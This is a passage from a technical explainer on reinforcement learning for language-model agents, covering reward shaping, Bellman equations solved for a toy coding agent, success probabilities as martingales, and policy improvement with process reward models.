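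Checks can also be a poor measure of progress. A programmer may need to break several tests to restructure code before fixing a bug, and ProCredit would penalise the turn that broke them if those tests were among its checks. Later repairs would restore the lost reward, so the total would be right, but the credit for individual turns would still be uneven.

### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

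Extra rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose a coding agent earned 0.1 whenever a failing test began to pass and lost nothing when a test broke. It could collect rewards indefinitely by breaking and repairing the same function. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids such problems. It uses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

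$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping. Over a whole attempt, almost everything cancels, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, since the attempt starts there, but it can affect where the attempt ends, so $\Phi(s_T)$ can change its preferences. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second is better, but with shaping the agent gets $1000\gamma$ for the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second, so it prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

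The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a step limit. A state where one attempt stops can keep its usual potential in attempts that continue past it. With this change, shaping subtracts the same constant from the return of every attempt that starts in the same state, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can make a worse policy look best in some MDP.

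With $\gamma = 1$, ProCredit's progress reward has the required form, with the potential $\Phi = c f$. (In the runs with $\gamma = 0.95$, the reward was still the plain change in progress, which left an additional bonus for passing checks early.) But ProCredit deliberately does not set the potential to zero at the end. The total score of an attempt is therefore

$$S = R + c\,(f_T - f_0).$$

Setting the final potential to zero would subtract $c f_T$ on the last turn. All failed attempts at a task would then have the same score again, which would remove the information the method was meant to add.

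Ma and colleagues rely on a different condition, that some policy completes the task with certainty. They prove that the policies with the highest expected score are then exactly those that always succeed, because $R$ and $f_T$ can each be at most 1 and a policy reaches both limits only by always succeeding. The condition holds in AppWorld, which is deterministic and has a reference solution for each task. The condition can fail for a coding task that depends on an unreliable service.

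Even when the condition holds, the score may not rank imperfect policies by their chance of success. Suppose one policy succeeds 15 percent of the time and passes no checks when it fails, while another never succeeds but always passes 60 percent of the checks. With $c = 0.5$, the expected scores are $0.15 \times 1.5 = 0.225$ and $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, so training would favour the policy that never completes the task. A perfect policy would beat both with a score of 1.5, but a model in training may be far from perfect.

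Shaping also changes what a value means. With a potential that ends at zero, the value of every state $s$ under a fixed policy falls by $\Phi(s)$. All action values in $s$ fall by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. With ProCredit's rewards and $\gamma = 1$, a state's value is the probability of success plus $c$ times the expected progress still to come. Suppose two of the three alarm checks already pass, and the agent will complete the last one with probability 0.5 and otherwise change nothing. The value of this state is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.58$, although the chance of success is 0.5.

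## State values, action values and the Bellman equations

Rewards and the discount factor determine the return of a finished attempt. The value of a state is the average return over all the ways an attempt could continue from there, so it also applies to attempts still in progress.

### Definitions

Fix a policy $\pi$. The state value is the expected return from state $s$ when $\pi$ chooses every action:

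$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,].$$

The action value is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and $\pi$ chooses every action after that:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid (s_t, a_t) = (s,a)\,].$$

Both expectations average over the environment's replies and the policy's later choices. The action value is defined even for an action $a$ that $\pi$ would never choose. For example, deleting the settings file has an action value even if the agent never deletes it, because the agent could still follow $\pi$ from the resulting state.

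The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Since $\pi$ chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the state value is the average of the action values:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The advantages in any state therefore average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities. An advantage does not measure how good the state is. For example, an action worth 0.90 in a state worth 0.95 has an advantage of −0.05, while an action worth 0.10 in a state worth 0.05 has an advantage of +0.05.

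Values also differ from rewards. In an example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid and gets a reward of -1 whenever it walks into the edge. One special square gives a reward of 10 and then moves the agent to a square on the edge. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the special square's value is only 8.8, because the agent will probably walk into the edge soon afterwards. Another special square gives a reward of 5 but has a value of 5.3, because it moves the agent to a square from which it may reach another bonus by chance. The difference is clearer in most agent tasks, where every reward before the last is 0 but the values of the states along the way can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

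### Deriving the Bellman equations

The Bellman equations relate the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. They come from a property of the return. Taking $\gamma$ out of every term after the first gives

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\,(r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots) = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of the action value gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
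Q^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_t + \gamma G_{t+1} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,] \\
&= R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_{t+1} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ s_{t+1} = s'\,] \\
&= R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1} = s'\,] \\
&= R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V^\pi(s').
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line splits the expectation according to which state comes next. The third line drops $s$ and $a$ from the condition, which is valid only if the next state has the Markov property and the policy depends only on that state. The last line uses the definition of the state value.

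Averaging over the policy's choice of action gives the Bellman equation for state values:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big].$$

Writing $V^\pi(s')$ as an average of action values instead gives the Bellman equation for action values:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a').$$

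These are called the Bellman expectation equations because both average over the policy's actions. In the textbook's grid, the four neighbours of the centre square have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75. Moving to any of them earns no reward, so the centre's value should be $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$, which matches the textbook's value of 0.7 to one decimal place.

### The coding agent, solved

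A small model of the coding agent has three states before the attempt ends. In $s_0$ the agent doesn't know the cause of the failing test, in $s_1$ it does, and in $s_2$ it has applied a wrong patch. Patching here includes running the test and submitting the work if the test passes.

| State | Action | Probability under $\pi$ | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, cause unknown | Read | 0.5 | $s_1$ (0.8) or $s_0$ again (0.2) |
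| $s_0$, cause unknown | Patch | 0.5 | Success (0.3) or $s_2$ (0.7) |
| $s_1$, cause known | Patch | 1 | Success (0.9) or $s_2$ (0.1) |
| $s_2$, wrong patch | Revert | 0.5 | $s_0$ |
| $s_2$, wrong patch | Give up | 0.5 | Failure |

The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A patch in $s_0$ succeeds with probability 0.3, so its expected reward is $R(s_0, \text{patch}) = 0.3$.

The model assumes that reverting a wrong patch returns the agent to exactly the state where it began. A real language model would still have the failed patch in its context and would probably try something else, so its chances would differ on the second visit. The simplification keeps the problem small enough to solve by hand.

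With $\gamma = 1$, the Bellman equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s_0,\text{read}) &= 0.8\,V(s_1) + 0.2\,V(s_0), \\
Q(s_0,\text{patch}) &= 0.3 + 0.7\,V(s_2), \\
V(s_0) &= 0.5\,Q(s_0,\text{read}) + 0.5\,Q(s_0,\text{patch}), \\
V(s_1) &= 0.9 + 0.1\,V(s_2), \\
V(s_2) &= 0.5\,V(s_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

Substituting the last equation into the one before it gives $V(s_1) = 0.9 + 0.05\,V(s_0)$. Everything can now be written in terms of $V(s_0)$:

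$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s_0,\text{read}) &= 0.8\,(0.9 + 0.05\,V(s_0)) + 0.2\,V(s_0) = 0.72 + 0.24\,V(s_0), \\
Q(s_0,\text{patch}) &= 0.3 + 0.35\,V(s_0), \\
V(s_0) &= 0.51 + 0.295\,V(s_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

So $V(s_0) = 0.51 / 0.705 \approx 0.723$, and the other values follow.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, each next-state value gets a factor of 0.9. The agent receives the reward on the transition that succeeds, so a patch that works at once still pays the full 1. The same substitutions give $V(s_2) = 0.45\,V(s_0)$ and $V(s_1) = 0.9 + 0.0405\,V(s_0)$, and then

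$$V(s_0) = 0.474 + 0.24633\,V(s_0), \qquad V(s_0) \approx 0.629.$$

| Quantity | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $V(s_0)$ | 0.723 | 0.629 |
| $V(s_1)$ | 0.936 | 0.925 |
| $V(s_2)$ | 0.362 | 0.283 |
| $Q(s_0,\text{read})$ | 0.894 | 0.780 |
| $Q(s_0,\text{patch})$ | 0.553 | 0.478 |
| $A(s_0,\text{read})$ | +0.170 | +0.151 |
| $A(s_0,\text{patch})$ | −0.170 | −0.151 |

Reading earns no reward itself, but it is much better than patching straight away, which earns 0.3 on average, because it usually leads to a state with value 0.936. Patching in $s_1$ has the highest action value in the problem, but its advantage is exactly 0. The agent always patches there, so the value of patching equals the value of the state.

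### Matrix form

Averaging the rewards and transitions over the policy turns the Bellman equation for state values into a system of linear equations with one equation per state. Let $r^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) R(s,a)$, and let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to the next under $\pi$. With the values in a vector $v$,

$$v = r^\pi + \gamma P^\pi v, \qquad (I - \gamma P^\pi)\,v = r^\pi, \qquad v = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} r^\pi.$$

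For the coding agent,

$$
P^\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.4 & 0.35 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
r^\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.15 \\ 0.9 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The rows of $P^\pi$ add up to less than 1 because the matrix leaves out the end of the attempt. At $\gamma = 1$ this omission is necessary. An end state that leads only to itself would add a row of zeros to $I - P^\pi$, and the matrix would have no inverse. (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, keep the end state and instead add a matrix with ones in that state's column.)

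The inverse has a useful interpretation. It equals the sum $I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \cdots$, so at $\gamma = 1$ each entry is the expected number of visits to one state when starting from another. Starting from $s_0$, the agent visits $s_0$ about 1.418 times (counting the start), $s_1$ about 0.567 times and $s_2$ about 0.553 times. Multiplying the visits by the expected reward per visit gives

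$$1.418 \times 0.15 + 0.567 \times 0.9 \approx 0.213 + 0.511 \approx 0.723.$$

About 70 percent of the agent's successes therefore come from patches it makes after finding the cause.

The visits also add up to the expected length of an attempt, which is 2.54 turns from $s_0$. If a developer subtracted 0.01 from the reward for each turn, the value of $s_0$ would fall by about 0.025. Attempts that begin by reading last 2.49 turns on average, compared with 2.59 for those that begin by patching, because wrong patches lead to extra turns later.

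### Solving the equations in sweeps

Another way to find the values is to start from a guess and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. Each sweep replaces every state's value with the right-hand side of its equation, computed from the old values. If all values start at zero and $\gamma = 1$, the coding agent's values change as follows.

| Sweep | $V(s_0)$ | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
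| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.900 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.908 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.936 | 0.361 |
| Exact | 0.723 | 0.936 | 0.362 |

In the second sweep, for example, $V(s_0)$ becomes $0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0 = 0.525$. Sweep $k$ gives the probability of success within $k$ turns, so 0.589 is also the agent's chance of success from $s_0$ with three turns left, provided that it doesn't change its behaviour as the limit approaches.

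A sweep can also use each new value as soon as it is available. Updating $s_1$ first, then $s_0$ and then $s_2$ gives $V(s_0) = 0.510$ after one sweep and 0.660 after two. The ordinary method needs four sweeps to get that far.

If the state is the full history, no state can recur within an attempt. A single pass from the longest histories back to the shortest would then give every value exactly, but there are far too many histories to list. With only 20 possible combinations of command and reply per turn, there are about $10^{13}$ histories of ten turns, so developers estimate state and action values for real agents from sampled runs.

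### When the equations have only one solution

The values always satisfy the Bellman equations if they exist, but that doesn't guarantee that other numbers can't satisfy them too. For $\gamma$ below 1, a short proof rules this out. Flemming (2024), in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, supplies it because the textbook leaves it out. Suppose $v_1$ and $v_2$ both solve the equation. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards, which leaves

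$$|v_1(s) - v_2(s)| = \gamma\, \Big| \sum_{s'} P^\pi(s' \mid s)\,\big(v_1(s') - v_2(s')\big) \Big| \le \gamma \max_{s'} |v_1(s') - v_2(s')|.$$

This holds in every state, including the one where the two solutions differ most. The largest difference is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

The same argument explains why sweeps work. Each sweep is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$. *MDP Basics*, a set of lecture notes, proves that after $k$ sweeps the largest error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the original. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this guarantees a hundredfold reduction only after 459 sweeps. The error often shrinks faster than this bound. For the coding agent, it roughly halves with every sweep even at $\gamma = 1$, because the agent's attempts end quickly.

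At $\gamma = 1$ the proof fails, and whether the Bellman equations have a unique solution depends on the policy. If an agent rereads the same file forever, its return is 0, but the Bellman equation for its state reduces to $V(s) = V(s)$, which any number satisfies.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy proper if it reaches the end of the task with probability 1 from every state. They show that the equations for a proper policy have exactly one solution at $\gamma = 1$, with the value of the end state fixed at 0. The reason is that the chance of ending plays the part of the discount. Let $w(s)$ be the expected number of turns left from state $s$, and let $w_{\max}$ be the largest of these. Since one turn always passes, $w(s) = 1 + \sum_{s'} P^\pi(s' \mid s)\, w(s')$. If two guesses differ by at most $c\,w(s)$ in every state, then after one sweep they differ by at most

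$$c \sum_{s'} P^\pi(s' \mid s)\, w(s') = c\,(w(s) - 1) \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{w_{\max}}\Big)\, c\, w(s).$$

So each sweep shrinks the difference, measured relative to the time remaining, by a fixed factor. For the coding agent, $w_{\max}$ is 2.54 and the factor is at most 0.61.

A step limit makes every policy proper, because every episode must end by that limit. *Stochastic shortest path problems* explains that a task with a fixed number of steps fits this framework once the state includes the step count. Most agent tasks have a step limit, so agents can be evaluated with the usual choice of $\gamma = 1$.

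### The Bellman optimality equation

A different equation describes the best that any policy could do. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy achieves from $s$. Then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The Bellman optimality equation takes a maximum over actions, whereas the expectation equation averages over the policy's choices. Jiang (2026), in the MIT course notes *6.4110 Spring 2026 Recitation*, warns students that evaluating a fixed policy involves no maximisation. Confusing the two equations gives the wrong answer for a real agent. In the coding example with $\gamma = 1$, $V^*(s_0) = 1$ because an agent that always read first and never gave up would eventually succeed, but the actual agent succeeds 72 percent of the time.

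The maximum also makes the equation nonlinear, so no matrix inverse solves it. For $\gamma$ below 1 it still has a unique solution, because the best of several options can't change by more than the option that changes most. At $\gamma = 1$ it can have many solutions even in simple tasks. Suppose an agent can submit work that passes with probability 0.6, or reread a file, which changes nothing and costs nothing. The optimality equation for its state is

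$$v = \max\{0.6,\ v\},$$

and every number from 0.6 upwards satisfies it. If the agent instead follows a fixed policy that submits half the time, the equation is $v = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5\,v$, and the only solution is 0.6. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis construct a similar case with a loop of two states, and trace the problem to the fact that going round the loop forever costs nothing.

An agent that follows the correct optimal values can still fail when $\gamma = 1$. Flemming describes a row of three cells in which an agent earns 1 on reaching the right-hand cell. Moving left first only delays the reward, so both moves have an optimal value of 1 in both of the other cells. An agent that always picks an action with the highest value could therefore walk back and forth forever and earn nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving right from the middle cell is worth 1 and moving left is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$,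 which breaks the tie. A small penalty per turn would also break the tie.

### Values as probabilities of success

If $\gamma = 1$ and the only reward is a final $R$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, the return from every step equals $R$. The average of a number that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s] = \Pr{}_{\!\pi}(\text{success} \mid s), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \Pr{}_{\!\pi}(\text{success} \mid s,a).$$

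The 0.723 for the coding agent is therefore its chance of eventually fixing the test. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses the action value in this sense as the target for a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of an attempt. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), a paper on robots, states the result as the probability of reaching a goal before a failure, where either one ends the attempt. For a coding agent, failures would include giving up and running out of turns.

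This interpretation fails under several common choices, such as discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the coding agent's $V(s_0)$ is 0.629 although its chance of success is still 0.723, because discounting reduces the return from a success by about 13 percent on average. Someone who saw only the 0.629 couldn't tell whether the agent was unreliable or slow.

Training rewards often also include a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) writes the final reward of a reasoning model as

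$$R_\beta = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ marks whether the answer $y$ to question $x$ is correct, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The value is still the expected final reward, but it equals the probability of a correct answer only when $\beta = 0$.

Some rewards do not depend on task success. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger model's probability for that token to the small model's. The definitions of $V$, $Q$ and the advantage are unchanged, but the value of a state measures how closely the rest of the small model's text will match the larger model, and it is at most 0.

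### Comparing actions by what follows them

With no reward before the end, the Bellman equation for an action that doesn't end the attempt reduces to

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

An agent that can estimate the value of states can also compare actions by the states they lead to. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, using a 4-billion-parameter model on household tasks. The reward was 1 for finishing within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, and the model could see the step count. At each step the policy proposed four actions. The researchers ran each distinct action for one step in a copy of the environment, and a critic estimated the value of the resulting state. The agent then took the action whose resulting state had the highest estimated value.

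This raised the success rate to 70 percent, compared with 54 percent for one sampled action and 57 percent for a majority vote among the four. Most of the improvement came from valuing states in the middle of the task, since a version that looked only for actions that finished the task at once, and otherwise took a vote, reached just under 60 percent. The method needs an environment that can be copied, but using a trained model's prediction of the next observation instead still gave 66 percent.

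The critic had learned the values of the original policy, but the agent that used them followed a better one. This can work because a policy that always picks an action with the highest $Q^\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi$ from every state, a result called the policy improvement theorem. Flemming shows that at $\gamma = 1$ the theorem needs an extra condition, for instance that attempts under both policies always end within a fixed number of steps. The 40-step limit meets this condition. The theorem also assumes exact values, which a critic only estimates.

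### Why success probabilities have no predictable drift

Let $p_t$ be the probability of success after $t$ turns, with $p_t = V^\pi(s_t)$ while the attempt is running and $p_t = R$ once it has ended. (The end state itself has a value of 0, since no more rewards follow, so $p_t$ records the outcome instead.) When $\pi$ chooses the actions, the Bellman equation becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,p_{t+1} \mid h_t\,] = p_t,$$

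where $h_t$ is the history. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale. The success probability goes up and down during an attempt, but nobody who knows only the history can predict which way it will move on average. If the history already implied that the chance would rise to 0.8, it would be 0.8 now.

From $s_0$, the coding agent's success probability moves from 0.723 to one of four values.

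| After the next turn | Probability | New chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Cause known | 0.40 | 0.936 |
| Cause still unknown | 0.10 | 0.723 |
| Wrong patch | 0.35 | 0.362 |
| Success | 0.15 | 1 |

The average of the new chances, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.723. Once the agent has chosen its action, the expected change is no longer zero. It equals the action's advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,p_{t+1} - p_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,] = A^\pi(s,a).$$

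Reading raises the chance of success by 0.170 on average, patching lowers it by 0.170, and the agent does each half the time. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), which applies these identities to training robots, stresses that this probability depends on the policy, the history and the remaining budget of steps. A probability of 0 therefore means this policy will fail from here, although another policy might still succeed.

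The absence of drift holds across all attempts together, but not within a group selected by outcome. After the first turn, the average chance of success is 0.828 among the coding agent's attempts that eventually succeed and 0.451 among those that fail. A developer who plots only the successful attempts will see the curve rise and may conclude that the agent makes steady progress, but selecting attempts by their outcome would produce a rise even if it did not.

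The property gives a simple test for a monitor that predicts success. If its predictions rise by 0.02 per turn on average over all attempts, some of them are wrong. The monitor may be too pessimistic early on or too optimistic later, or it may have learned from an older version of the agent. The last problem is routine during training, because a critic estimates the success of the policy that produced its data, and *TPPO* (2026) notes that the correct estimate changes whenever the policy does.

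A drift in value can also be legitimate. With a discount, the value grows on average by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per turn while there are no rewards, because the end is getting closer. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a value of 0.50 becomes 0.56 after one turn in which nothing useful happened.

Shortening the context can also make the value estimate jump. In the earlier example of the deleted settings file, an estimate based on the context alone would jump from 0.2 to 0.65 once the summary left out the deletion, even though nothing in the project had changed. Anyone who had read the full history could have predicted this jump.

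Finally, the martingale property limits how much single turns can matter. The changes $p_{t+1} - p_t$ are uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add up to the variance of the final outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\Big] = p_0\,(1 - p_0) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

For the coding agent the total is $0.723 \times 0.277 \approx 0.20$, spread over two or three turns, so each turn can change its chance of success a lot. In attempts of 100 turns, the average squared change is at most 0.0025, so a typical turn changes the chance of success by 0.05 or less. A few turns can still be decisive, but then most of the others must matter very little. Gao and colleagues found similarly small differences between alternative actions. Among pairs that seemed to differ in their chance of success, the median gap between the critic's two values was 0.008.

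## How values depend on the policy that finishes the task

Reading has a value of 0.894 for the coding agent because the agent patches as soon as it knows the cause and, after a wrong patch, reverts half the time. An action's value depends on the continuation policy, which chooses every action after it. The same command in the same state can therefore be a good move for one agent and a bad one for another.

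### What determines the continuation policy

The continuation policy of a language model agent depends on the model's weights, the prompt, the sampling temperature, the available tools, how the harness handles memory, and the step budget. Changing any of these can change every value in the task. For example, if the prompt forbids reverting files without permission, the coding agent can no longer recover from a wrong patch by reverting it on its own. At temperature 0, the model always picks its most probable next token, so a command it writes one time in five at a higher temperature may never appear. If the harness drops the error trace from the context, the agent may have to find the cause a second time. With one turn left, reading a file has no value because the agent has no turn left to use what it learns.

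*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports how models with different weights performed on the same 134 household games in ALFWorld, with the same prompt and a limit of 30 actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 76 percent of the games, GPT-4o 66 percent and GPT-4o mini 30 percent. With a reward of 1 for success and no discount, these percentages estimate the average value of the starting states under each model's policy.

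Which starting states were promising also depended on the model. GPT-4o finished 92 percent of the games that required moving an object and 35 percent of those that required cleaning it first. A fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters finished 63 percent of the first kind and 74 percent of the second. Each category has only a few dozen games, but both differences between the models are too large to plausibly be noise.

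When a large model writes a plan and a smaller one carries it out, the plan's value is the smaller model's chance of succeeding with it. A plan that only the large model could follow therefore has a low value.

### The coding agent with other habits

Two small changes to the coding agent show how far values can move. Both use $\gamma = 1$ and leave the environment alone.

First, suppose the agent always reverts a wrong patch and never gives up. Then $V(s_2) = V(s_0)$, every attempt eventually succeeds, and reading and patching in $s_0$ are both worth 1. The first action no longer affects whether the agent succeeds, but it still affects how long the task takes, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, reading would be worth 0.837 and patching 0.750.

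Second, suppose the agent reverts half the time, as before, but rarely acts on what it learns. Once it knows the cause, it patches only one time in five, and otherwise goes on reading until its budget runs out. Now

$$V(s_1) = 0.2\,(0.9 + 0.1\,V(s_2)) = 0.18 + 0.01\,V(s_0),$$

and the action values in $s_0$ become

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s_0,\text{read}) &= 0.8\,V(s_1) + 0.2\,V(s_0) = 0.144 + 0.208\,V(s_0), \\
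Q(s_0,\text{patch}) &= 0.3 + 0.35\,V(s_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

Averaging the two gives $V(s_0) = 0.222 / 0.721 \approx 0.308$.

| Agent | $V(s_0)$ | $V(s_1)$ | $Q(s_0,\text{read})$ | $Q(s_0,\text{patch})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.723 | 0.936 | 0.894 | 0.553 |
| Always reverts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps reading | 0.308 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.408 |

For the agent that keeps reading, patching blindly has about twice the value of looking for the cause. Finding the cause lowers its chance of success from 0.308 to 0.183. A person reviewing the log would probably approve of the reading. Reading would be good advice for a competent programmer, but the reviewer would be wrong to expect it to help this agent.

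### Improving a policy

In its general form, the policy improvement theorem covers any new policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ in every state when it chooses one action and then hands back to $\pi$:

$$\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) \ge V^\pi(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The theorem concludes that $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state.

Suppose the original coding agent now always reads in $s_0$ and changes nothing else. The condition holds because, under the original policy, reading in $s_0$ is worth 0.894 and the state itself is worth 0.723. The new value satisfies $V(s_0) = 0.72 + 0.24\,V(s_0)$, so it is $0.72 / 0.76 \approx 0.947$.

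This is higher than 0.894 because $Q^\pi(s_0,\text{read})$ is the expected return when the agent reads once and then goes back to the old policy $\pi$. If a search fails, or a wrong patch sends the agent back to $s_0$, the old policy patches blindly half the time, while the new policy $\pi'$ reads again. Following the new policy for one turn before returning to the old one gives 0.894, two turns give 0.928, three give 0.934, and the sequence approaches 0.947. The proof of the theorem works in the same way. Each extra turn of $\pi'$ never lowers the expected return, and in the limit the agent follows $\pi'$ on every turn.

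A result called the performance difference lemma gives the exact size of the gain. With $\gamma = 1$,

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_s N^{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A^\pi(s,a),$$

where $N^{\pi'}(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ under the new policy, starting from $s_0$. The new agent visits $s_0$ about $1/(1-0.24) \approx 1.316$ times, and reading has an advantage of 0.170 each time, so the gain is $1.316 \times 0.170 \approx 0.224$. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves the lemma with the roles exchanged, using the old policy's visits and the new policy's action values. The old agent visits $s_0$ 1.418 times and patches on half of those visits, and under the new policy reading is worth 0.316 more than patching. The gain is again $1.418 \times 0.5 \times 0.316 \approx 0.224$.

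Flemming's condition for $\gamma = 1$ is a fixed limit on the number of steps. The coding agent doesn't meet it, because its search could fail any number of times in a row. But the only term that could invalidate the proof is the old policy's value of the state reached after $N$ steps, and that term also vanishes if attempts under the new policy end with probability 1, as they do here. The inequality must hold in every state, not just on average over some collection of states.

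A greedy policy always picks an action with the highest $Q^\pi$, so it meets the inequality. For the original coding agent, the greedy policy reads in $s_0$ and reverts in $s_2$, so one round of improvement is enough to make success certain. In general, more rounds are necessary. Policy iteration, Howard's method from the catalogue problem, alternates between computing the current policy's values and making the policy greedy for them. Flemming proves that, for $\gamma$ below 1, a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy for its own action values, so the algorithm can stop when the current policy meets this condition.

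A language model can run this loop without any training. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method called In-Context Policy Iteration, in which the model uses a record of past interactions in its prompt to imitate the recent policy and predict transitions and rewards. The method simulates what would follow each action, averages the returns and takes the action with the highest average. It adds new experience to the record, so the simulated continuations follow the policy as it changes. The method matched or beat standard tabular Q-learning on six problems, all with few states and actions.

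### Why the values need refitting

The agent that keeps reading needs two rounds of improvement. In this example, the harness decides at random whether to revert a wrong patch, so the agent controls only its choices in $s_0$ and $s_1$.

| Round | Choice in $s_0$ | Choice in $s_1$ | $Q(s_0,\text{read})$ | $Q(s_0,\text{patch})$ | $V(s_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Read or patch equally | Usually keep reading | 0.208 | 0.408 | 0.308 |
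| 1 | Patch | Patch | 0.831 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 2 | Read | Patch | 0.947 | 0.632 | 0.947 |

Under the first policy, patching in $s_0$ is worth more than reading, because the agent makes poor use of what it learns from reading. Once the agent knows the cause, it should patch, since $Q(s_1,\text{patch}) \approx 0.915$. After it learns to do so, the value of reading rises from 0.208 to 0.831. The original values were exact for the old policy but not for the new one, so an agent that kept following them would still patch in $s_0$ and stay at 0.462.

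Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, applies policy iteration to a trained language model. (Xi and colleagues use the same name for a different method.) The state is the history, an action is a whole model output, and the process reward model is an estimate of $Q^\pi$. Each iteration has three stages:

1. The current policy $\pi_{i-1}$ makes many attempts, several per task so that the same state and action recur. For each such pair, the average return of the attempts that pass through it becomes the target.
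2. A second language model learns to predict these targets.
3. The policy learns to write outputs with high predicted values, subject to a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{i-1}$.

The third stage solves

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\big),$$

where $Q_\phi$ is the fitted score and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different the two policies' probabilities are. The penalty uses the previous policy and not the original one, because $\pi_{i-1}$ produced the data behind the scores.

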